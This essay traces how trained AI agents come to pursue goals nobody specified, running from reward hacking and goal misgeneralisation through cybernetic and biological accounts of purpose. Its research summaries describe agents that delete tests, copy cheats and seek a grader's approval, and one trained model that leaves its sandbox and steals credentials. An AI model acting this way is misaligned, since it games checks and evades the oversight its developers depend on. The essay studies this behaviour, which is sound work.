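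Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, which would explain why labels matter and why agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. They may also learn from the record that a method works, which would explain why many copied a rejected cheat. The experiments support both explanations to some degree.

Vaid also looked for evidence of permission in the internal activity of a small open model. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is allowed, the activity scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so the label experiments are the better evidence.

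Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a single cheat could spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. But when agents continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

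Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to other kinds of work. The experiments still complicate the question of who sets an objective. A human wrote the rule against cheating, and the agents broke it. A human also wrote the sentence about acceptance, which made cheating more common although it didn't tell the agents to cheat. The agents took the method from the code of a teammate who had given them no instructions.

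The instructions do not explain all of the behaviour either. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model in the study, never cheated. When it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in training may be part of the reason, but notes that another research group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Models given the same assignment and record can thus form opposite subgoals.

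## Goals that training produces without anyone specifying them

If two companies' coding agents receive the same instruction, and one repairs the library while the other deletes the checks, the difference probably comes from how the companies trained their models.

### Four things people call "the objective"

Someone who asks for a trained agent's objective could mean any of four things.

| Sense of "objective" | What it is | In the coding agent |
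|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | The result they hoped for, which they may never have written down | Software that works |
| The specified objective | What they wrote down for training | A reward whenever all the tests pass |
| The learned goal | What the trained system reliably works towards | Perhaps a test report that shows no failures |
| The instruction in use | What a user asks for after training | "Get the failing tests to pass" |

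Deleting the checks separates the first two, because it earns the full reward and leaves the software broken.

The reward and the learned goal can differ too. If the agent could see all the relevant tests in every training exercise, a clean report and a reward always came together, so training could not favour a model that worked towards one over a model that worked towards the other. The difference would show only later, for example when a company checks the agent's work with hidden tests.

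Finally, a developer might ask the agent to leave one test failing because it documents a known bug. An agent that has learned to work towards clean reports may suppress that test anyway. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which suggest that instructions can have little effect. Reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

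The European Commission's "explicit objectives" correspond to the reward in this example. Its "implicit objectives", which an observer deduces from behaviour, are closest to the learned goal.

### How reinforcement learning discovers subgoals

Researchers were building systems that learn their own subgoals well before language models could write plans. They wanted agents to learn long tasks, where a reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses this by dividing the task into parts that the agent can learn separately and reuse. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares these parts to subroutines in a computer program.

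The standard way to describe such a part is as an *option*, which consists of

- a set of states in which the option may start,
- a policy that chooses the actions while it runs, and
- a rule for when it stops.

Suppose a robot starts in the left room of a two-room building and gets a reward for reaching a charger in the right room. A single doorway connects the rooms, but nobody has told the robot about it.

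At first the robot moves almost at random. Suppose it reaches the charger in 20 of its first 100 runs. All 20 pass through the doorway, but only 8 of the 80 failed runs do. A square in the middle of the left room appears in 70% of both the successful and the failed runs, so visiting it is unrelated to success. A program that compares the successful and failed runs will pick out the doorway. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) calls such places bottleneck states and gives doorways as an example.

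The program then creates an option that can start anywhere in the left room and stops at the doorway. It trains the option's policy with a small separate reward for reaching the doorway. A higher-level policy learns when to use the option.

This saves a lot of searching. If the shortest route to the charger takes twelve moves and the robot can go in four directions, there are about 17 million possible sequences. Once an option covers the first six moves, there are only 4,096 possible sequences for the last six.

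An early method of this kind, which McGovern and Barto published in 2001, looked for landmark states in records of past runs. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the method needs at least one successful run to compare with the failures.

A human wrote the rule that turns bottlenecks into subgoals, but no human chose the doorway. The higher-level policy treats the doorway as a means of reaching the charger, while the option's own policy has only been rewarded for reaching the doorway, so for that policy it is the final goal. If someone moves the charger into the left room, the robot may keep walking to the doorway until the higher-level policy learns to stop using the option. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched set of subtasks can slow learning or lead to worse behaviour.

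### What training selects for and what the system pursues

Designers of hierarchical systems intend the agent to acquire subgoals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a trained network acquires an objective that nobody planned for. It distinguishes what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything.

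Hubinger and colleagues call something an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training program is an optimiser because it searches for weights that earn a high reward. They call its objective the *base objective*. The trained network might also run a search, for example by comparing plans before it acts. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that produced good results.

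In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects, and the reward function doesn't determine which.

The third term in their scheme is the *behavioural objective*, which is what a system appears to optimise, judging only by what it does. Even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. A lawyer who infers an implicit objective from behaviour therefore needs some reason to think that the system works towards the outcome and doesn't just produce it.

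A mesa-optimiser must run a search guided by an objective it represents internally, and it is hard to tell whether a large neural network does either. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know if search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Later experiments mostly tested behaviour in new situations, which doesn't require settling these questions.

### The coin at the end of the level

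The best-known of these experiments is by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the reward was for. This was not reward hacking, because the agent earned a low reward and the reward function was correct throughout.

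"Run to the end" is a guess about what the agent had learned, so Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall instead. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through in all 114 runs that reached it. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. Training had thus produced different proxies for the coin in two parts of the agent.

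Scores can hide goals that nobody specified. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.5% of them.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training does little to correct an unintended goal when the levels that expose it are rare. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst shortfall in any level instead of its average shortfall, so that a failure counts fully even if it occurs only in rare levels. This works only if the training includes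 some situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and designers cannot always think of them.

### Learned goals in language models

The CoinRun agent was a small network trained on only one game. Language models can read about how developers train and grade them, so they could also learn the goal of doing whatever the grader (the automated process that scores their outputs) will rate highly.

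Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this goal in snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

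Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to require it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, respectively. In a series of coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little.

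This is good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened a goal that OpenAI had not written down. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and gave an even number. But the snapshots came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. The invented documents may also have made honesty more salient in general, since both versions lowered the early snapshot's rate of broken promises.

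Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Learning to cheat to earn reward sharply increased a model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, though the training rewarded none of these. Further training with human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

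Researchers found a surprisingly effective remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model could still cheat and get rewards for it, but cheating now counted as following instructions, and the model developed much less of the other misbehaviour. The goal a model learns therefore depends on how the situation is described to it as well as on the reward function. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that researchers have a poor understanding of why it works.

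In a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations based on that summer's security incidents, the model left its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. A snapshot from before this training never did so. In its written reasoning, the trained model repeatedly mentioned the grader and the score.

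Where there was no clear grader, Qi and colleagues found no sign that the same model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. An inspector could therefore watch this model for a long time in ordinary use and see nothing wrong. The 2025 study did find sabotage, and the difference suggests that cheating in training doesn't always produce the same wider set of goals.

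Such training can also happen by accident. Rogero says that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months while the company was training them. After a crash in early July 2026, OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaw and continued the training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the system. Rogero argues that the training was reinforcing this behaviour because successful cheating raises scores.

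Some habits that training produces are too slight to count as goals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit spread to answers without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused model-written text as training data, and it grew again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. Nobody specified the habit, but there is no sign that the models worked towards mentioning goblins or found new ways to do so when something prevented it.

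### Systems that set their own tasks

In all these cases humans chose the training tasks. Some researchers let the agent choose those too. They call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", if it generates its own goals and learns by trying to reach them.

A common design uses two policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which one, called Alice, sets a target and the other, called Bob, tries to reach it. OpenAI used this method in 2020 to train a robot without writing its sequence of exercises by hand.

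*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. A single model invents programming problems, solves them, and learns from doing both. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. For instance, given the input 4 and a program that doubles numbers, the model has to work out the output, 8. In the other two types, it has to find an input that produces the given output or reconstruct the program.

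To score a proposed problem, the system lets the model attempt it several times. If r is the share of correct attempts, the reward for proposing the problem is

- 0 if r = 0 or r = 1
- 1 − r otherwise

A problem scores 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the model solves it in six. Impossible and trivial problems score zero, because the model can't learn much from them. The best version scored an average of 1.8 points higher across maths and coding tests than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

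"Zero data" refers only to the problems. The researchers still chose the three problem types, the scoring formula, the penalties for badly formatted answers and the Python software that runs each program and checks the result. They also started with a model already trained on a large body of text and code. So the model decided which problem to work on next, under criteria humans had set for what made a problem worth proposing.

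That rule is a specified objective, and it can differ from what its designers wanted. It gives the highest scores to problems the model hardly ever solves, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours problems of moderate difficulty. A problem the model can solve only by a lucky guess would also score well, but it teaches very little. The rule also doesn't determine what the trained model will pursue. One of the models, based on Llama 3.1, occasionally produced reasoning that no part of the scoring formula specified, and the researchers found it concerning enough to call for work on safer training.

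### When a means becomes an end

The coding agent's designers turned a means to working software into an end when they rewarded the agent for passing tests. This mistake is easy to make because people naturally reward signs of progress.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage that mistake can do. Its example has three states, which we can call waiting, preparing and finishing. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave waiting. It then loses 1 point for preparing, gains 20 for finishing, and returns to waiting. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or roughly 0.19 per step.

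Now suppose the designer rewards preparing with 1 point instead of penalizing it by 1 point, because preparing leads to something good. A full round then earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, but the agent can earn 1 point per step by staying in the preparing state. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to prepare forever. Under the original reward, that policy loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result.

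Reward functions learned from human choices are prone to this error. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, a system that observes her may conclude that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards can make this mistake. The agent in their example follows the mistaken reward exactly rather than drifting away from it.

An agent that turned a means into an end despite a correct reward would be more surprising. Langosco and colleagues came close to showing this with a maze in which an agent collects keys to open chests. Only opening chests earned a reward, but there were twice as many chests as keys during training, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest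 of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

The agent pursued keys past the point where they were useful, but we don't know that it ever treated them as a means of opening chests. It may have learned to collect keys directly, since keys were easier to get than opened chests and nothing in training penalized it for confusing the two. In that case the keys were an end from the start, rather than a means that became one.

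To show a real change, a researcher would first have to establish that the agent pursued something only because it helped. Ward and colleagues' test can establish this, because such an agent should stop pursuing the thing when it is guaranteed anyway or no longer makes a difference. After further training, the researcher would have to repeat the test and find that the agent now pursues the thing regardless and does worse on the original objective as a result. The researcher would also have to show that the agent knows the thing no longer helps, since it might otherwise just be mistaken, and that it finds new routes when the old one is blocked, since it might otherwise be repeating a habit.

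In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The key evidently attracted the model, but the model left it alone in most runs, and the researchers had not trained it to fetch keys. It may have treated the key as useful simply because the key was in the maze.

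Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide the best evidence that a goal can persist after training stops rewarding it. They trained small agents to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then retrained most of them with a different object as the target. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, including some it had never seen. The retrained agents still favoured features of their first target, though the second round of training had not rewarded those features. The agents' choices were also consistent enough that, for about 90% of new pairs, a simple ranking of objects predicted which one an agent would usually pick. However, the first target had always been a final goal, so the experiment does not show that a means can become a final goal.

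The evidence from language models is weaker on this point. Højmark and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by saving snapshots of the coding agent during training and giving each one the same job. The job would be to correct the documentation of a program whose tests the developer will delete in the morning. Each snapshot would have to state in its plan that the tests no longer matter. If early snapshots ignored the failing tests but late ones spent the night repairing them and left the documentation wrong, passing tests would have become a goal in itself. But if a reminder from the developer were enough to send the late snapshots back to the documentation, habit would be the better explanation.

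## Cybernetic accounts of purpose as feedback

In experiments like the one with the snapshots, researchers infer a system's goal from what it does when its circumstances change. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defended this way of identifying goals in a 1943 paper that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

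### Behaviour steered by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The observer studies only the object's inputs and outputs and ignores how it is built, so the same terms apply to a cat chasing a mouse and to a torpedo homing in on a ship.

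Many machines are not purposeful in this sense. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move towards any particular final condition. Someone may use a gun for a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target correct its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

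This correction is negative feedback. The gap between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. In the paper, "teleological" refers only to purposeful behaviour of this kind. A snake's strike is too fast for any correction, so it is purposeful but not teleological. However, the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback.

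Feedback also removes the old worry that explaining behaviour by its goal requires a future event to cause a present one, because a present error can cause the movement.

### One cycle of a thermostat

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C, which engineers call the reference value. The thermostat subtracts the temperature at its sensor from the reference value to get the error. To avoid constant switching, it turns the heating on when the error reaches 0.5 °C and off when it reaches −0.5 °C.

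1. The room has cooled to 19.8 °C. The error is 0.2, and the heating stays off.
2. At 19.5 °C the error is 0.5, and the heating comes on.
3. At 20 °C the error is 0, but the heating keeps running.
4. At 20.5 °C the error is −0.5. The heating goes off, and the room starts to cool again.

If someone opens a window, a thermostat turns the heating on sooner and keeps it on longer, without needing a sensor for windows. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes the same point about a car's cruise control, which can hold 65 miles per hour without detecting the hill, headwind or trailer that would otherwise slow the car.

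The human sets the thermostat's objective through the reference value. The sensor, the subtraction and the switch would work the same way if that value were 12 °C.

Even so, the reference value differs slightly from what the person wanted. They wanted a warm room, but the thermostat only keeps its sensor at 20 °C. If they put a lamp under the sensor, it may read 20 °C while the sofa is at 16 °C. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, states that control systems control what they sense. To make such a system useful, people must ensure that its input depends only on the effect they care about. The coding agent that deletes the checks in its tests breaks this condition. Its test report shows no failures but no longer depends on whether the software works.

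### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions in the 1943 paper were far too broad. The paper defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a motionless object would then count as behaving whenever things moved around it.

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) recounts a similar problem with the definition of purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues had given the roulette wheel as an example of a machine designed for purposelessness. But if someone adds a weight to one side, the wheel tends to stop with that side at the bottom, which is a definite final condition. A clock that happens to break at midnight on 1 January also reaches a definite correlation with an event. Under the 1943 definition, both the weighted wheel and the broken clock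 would count as purposeful.

Taylor also asked about goals that are absent. A torpedo's target exists and sends out signals, but people often look for things that aren't there. Nahas finds the same problem in a 1918 example from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in which someone hunts for a pin. The search can continue even if there is no pin, so it cannot be a response to one. Goals that are never reached raise a similar problem. If a torpedo runs out of fuel and sinks, its final condition is to lie on the seabed, but nobody would say the seabed was its goal.

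Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their paper. They accepted the weighted wheel and, according to Nahas, made room for passive purposeful behaviour, which included both the wheel and a compass needle. They also insisted that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. In an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human drove the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

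It makes very little difference to the man on the road, and the example is a good argument for describing people and machines in the same terms. But it doesn't resolve the problem of the missing pin, and if a compass needle has a purpose, the word no longer distinguishes much. Taylor answered that fundamental questions remained, and proposed an account of purpose based on beliefs and desires. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports a different, later objection from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought feedback made goal-directed processes more precise but was not what made them goal-directed.

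An account based on reference values handles Taylor's cases better. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 30 °C in a house that the boiler can only heat to 22 °C. The room never reaches 30 °C, but the heating keeps running because the error is still 8 °C. The goal is represented in the machine, so it doesn't have to exist anywhere else. The stopped clock and the weighted wheel contain no reference value, so neither has a goal in this sense.

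The drawback is that an observer now has to know something about the inside of the system, which the 1943 method was meant to avoid. Powers suggested a way to infer this from outside, by disturbing something and seeing whether the system resists. The hands of the stopped clock stay where we push them. But the weighted wheel rolls back even though it has no reference value, so resistance alone doesn't prove that a system has one.

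### Dials and road signs

If goals are reference values, it matters who sets them. Powers thought that a diagram in Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) had misled a generation of life scientists on this point. It showed an arrow labelled "input" going into the comparator, the part that does the subtraction. The arrow stood for the reference signal, which engineers draw as an input because a person operates the machine by setting it. Psychologists took it for a stimulus, such as a light or a sound.

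According to Powers, living things have no such input. The world reaches them only through their senses, and processes inside the organism set the reference signals. When a volunteer has to keep a pointer on a mark, the experimenter can't adjust the volunteer's reference value. If the volunteer prefers to hold the pointer slightly to one side, the experimenter has to stop and persuade them to do otherwise.

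*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* compares a cruise control with a human driver. Pressing a button changes the speed that the cruise control maintains. A speed limit sign only reaches the driver's eyes, and the driver may slow down, ignore it or speed up to annoy a passenger.

Internal reference values can also change. During a fever, the body's reference value may rise from 37 °C to about 39 °C without anyone outside the body setting it. A person at 38 °C is already warmer than usual, but shivers and reaches for a blanket because the body is still below its new reference value.

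An instruction to the coding agent enters the model as text, along with error messages and other input, and the model's weights determine what happens next. It therefore controls the agent less directly than a dial controls a thermostat, since the dial sets the target temperature itself. Models usually follow instructions because companies train them to, but in METR's tests, asking models not to reward hack made little difference.

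The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits a machine set by a dial well, because the machine uses the number the person chooses. When a person gives a model an instruction, they define the text but not necessarily what the model works towards.

### Loops that set goals for other loops

Powers also proposed that control systems in the nervous system form a hierarchy, in which only the lowest systems act on muscles and higher systems set the reference values of the systems below them.

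A heating system can work in the same way. Suppose an upper loop controls the temperature of the room, and a lower loop controls the temperature of the water in the radiators. A person sets the room's reference value to 20 °C. The upper loop then sets the water's reference value by the rule

water reference = 40 + 10 × room error

| Room temperature | Room error | Reference value for the water |
|---|---|---|
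| 18 °C | 2 | 60 °C |
| 19 °C | 1 | 50 °C |
| 20 °C | 0 | 40 °C |
| 17 °C, after someone opens a window | 3 | 70 °C |

If the water is at 45 °C when the room is at 18 °C, the lower loop has an error of 15 °C and fires the burner until the water reaches 60 °C. When the room warms to 19 °C, the water's reference value drops to 50 °C. The water is now 10 °C too hot, so the burner stops.

The person chose only the target of 20. The machine set the targets of 60, 50, 40 and 70, and the person probably never saw them. A definition built on human-given objectives still covers this system, since everything it does serves the target of 20. But an inspector investigating why a radiator burned a child's hand needs to know that the machine set a target of 70.

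Powers proposed eleven levels for humans. In *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a Mr Smith walks to the shop to buy a newspaper so that he can check share prices, which he follows to build up enough wealth to retire at sixty. Asking why he does something leads up the hierarchy, and asking how he does it leads down. The same questions apply to the coding agent. The developer asked it to pass the tests, and the agent set every goal below that itself: it installed the library to get rid of the error messages, and it aimed to get rid of those to pass the tests.

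The agent differs from the heating system in two ways. First, anyone who knows the room temperature and the rule the engineer wrote can calculate the water's reference values, but nobody wrote a rule from which one could calculate that the agent would install a library. Second, the upper loop keeps adjusting the lower one, whereas the coding agent may write its helper's assignment only once. If the wire between the loops were cut after the water was set to 70 °C, the water would stay at 70 °C however warm the room got. The helper similarly keeps searching for a setting that nobody needs any more.

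### Machines that change their own settings

In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units. Each unit had a needle that could swing to either side, and the position of each needle affected the others. Ashby used the term *essential variables* for quantities that a system must keep within bounds to survive, such as an animal's blood sugar. In the homeostat, these were the needle positions, and the machine changed its own wiring when a needle went out of bounds.

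When a needle swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The switching continued until the needles returned to the middle. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and Ashby did not have to know which would work. He could reverse a connection, and the machine would go through new settings until it was stable again.

Ashby fixed the bounds and the list of settings, but the machine's search determined its final settings. Several combinations might keep the needles within bounds, so we can't infer from the bounds alone which one the machine has found. Training a neural network leaves a similar gap between the reward and what the network learns to pursue.

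In one respect, a definition built on human-given objectives fits the homeostat better than it fits a trained model. The homeostat keeps comparing its needles with Ashby's bounds while it runs, and it changes its settings whenever a needle moves outside them. A model in use normally has no such check, so nothing prompted a search for a better policy when the CoinRun agent began to miss the coin.

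The homeostat could not change its bounds. The systems theorists Russell Ackoff and Fred Emery reserved the word "purposeful" for systems that can change their goals under constant conditions, and so choose their ends as well as their means. A heating system that switches to cooling in July doesn't qualify, because the weather has changed. The coding agent doesn't qualify either when it finishes with the library and turns to the remaining failures, because the error messages have changed. It would qualify if it abandoned the goal of passing the tests for some other end while its instruction and the messages stayed the same.

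This is hard to test on language models. The software that runs them usually selects words partly at random, so two runs can diverge even with identical input. If one run repairs the library and the other deletes the checks, the system may still be aiming for a clean report in both. A run that drifts to an unrelated task may have just gone wrong. An observer would need evidence that the system had adopted the new task as a goal, for example that it kept pursuing it despite obstacles.

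The ISO/IEC definition of autonomy requires that a system be able to change its own goal, so an autonomous system is close to a purposeful system in this sense. The phrase "human-defined objectives" might describe only the goals it started with.

### The purpose put into the machine

Gordon Pask, another British cybernetician, distinguished between a goal *for* a system and a goal *in* it. The first is what people outside the system want from it, and the second is what the system's own workings are directed at. An ordinary clock has only a goal for it, which is to tell people the time. A thermostat has both, and they can come apart. People want a comfortable room from it, while its workings are directed at a sensor reading of 20 °C. (The philosopher Hans Jonas would not have granted even the thermostat a goal of its own. According to Nahas, Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving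 a purpose with carrying one out.)

The EU's AI Act distinguishes reasonably well between a goal for the system, which it calls the "intended purpose", and goals in the system, which are closer to what it calls "objectives". The older phrase "human-defined objectives" makes it easy to assume that whoever decides what a system is for has also decided what it will pursue.

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) warned that if people use a machine they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One example is a machine that plays war games. If the rules for victory don't match what a country actually wants, the machine may win on points with a strategy that sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Another example is the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry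 water and nearly drowns.

Wiener's warning assumes that people supply the purpose and that the machine will pursue whatever they put in, but not that they can foresee how it will do so. According to the article's subtitle, learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". This closely resembles the hierarchy in which a human sets only the top reference value. The European Commission's expert group described AI systems in similar terms in 2018.

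The people who trained the CoinRun agent rewarded it for exactly what they wanted, but it learned to pursue something else, so Wiener's advice would not have helped them.

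## Biological accounts of goals that nobody intended

Wiener wrote about purposes that people put into machines, but biologists have to describe goals that no designer set. A salmon swims from the sea back to the stream where it hatched, and a bacterium moves towards sugar. An explanation of what makes these goals real might also apply to the CoinRun agent, which headed for the end of the level although its designers wanted it to reach the coin.

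### Teleonomy, goals and functions

In 1958, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* for the goal-directedness of living things. The older word, *teleology*, also covered the idea that evolution itself follows a plan. Okasha explains that biologists wanted to reject that idea but still say that organisms behave in goal-directed ways.

Mayr called a process teleonomic if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, where it stops. He thought that feedback only made such processes more precise. He used "program" mainly to mean instructions in an organism's DNA, some of which learning can modify. Okasha doubts that DNA works like this, because the activity of genes depends heavily on their surroundings.

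A goal differs from a function. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because antlers don't do anything to reach an end. A behaviour can have both, and its goal can be different from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can confirm with lamps. Wright thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton follow the light but benefit from something that normally goes with it. The CoinRun agent similarly followed the level to its end, where the coin had always been.

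Philosophers discussed goals and functions together until the 1970s, then largely dropped goals. Okasha suggests that this was partly because cybernetics had lost prominence and partly because biologists routinely discuss functions but rarely goals. Desmond and Huneman add that biologists came to see an organism as a collection of useful traits, which natural selection had designed much as a watchmaker designs a watch. Apparent purposes then seemed to be just functions. Some researchers have recently revived the topic under the name of agency, but *Biological agency* argues that their idea is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

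Okasha also questions whether goal-directed processes have anything important in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb does not help us understand how a salmon finds its stream, and people readily see purposes where there are none. *Portia* spiders, for instance, seem to plan their detours around obstacles to reach prey, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

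### Many routes and recovery from disturbance

The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by what a system does. They required two features:

- *Plasticity*: the system can reach the same outcome from different starting points and by different routes.
- *Persistence*: when something disturbs the system, it makes changes that bring it back on course.

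Nagel's example is the water content of human blood. The body keeps it at about 90% by correcting deviations in either direction, such as those caused by a long drink or a day in the sun.

The biologist Daniel McShea accepts these features as the signs of goal-directedness and tries to explain them. Natural selection explains how the bacterium got its machinery, but does not steer the bacterium as it swims. In *Teleology*, he proposes that every goal-directed thing moves within a larger "field" that guides it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound that spreads from its target. The sound is present wherever the torpedo starts or strays, which accounts for both plasticity and persistence. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) emphasises that the field needs no mind behind it.

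McShea illustrates this kind of guidance with a helium balloon. If someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, its atoms move the same distance left on average, although any one of them may be moving to the right at the time. The example shows how a larger thing can direct smaller ones without fixing their every movement, although the atoms are not goal-directed. A goal-directed thing needs enough freedom to go off course and enough guidance to return.

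### A marble, a bacterium and a coding agent

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim, and it rolls back if pushed. It therefore has both plasticity and persistence, but few people would say that it has a goal. Nagel excluded it by adding a requirement called orthogonality (unrelated to Bostrom's thesis of that name), which is that the quantities involved must be able to vary independently of each other. In the bowl, a simple physical law fixes the force that returns the marble, given its position. The amount of water in the blood does not fix what the kidneys do in this way, since damaged kidneys may not respond to it.

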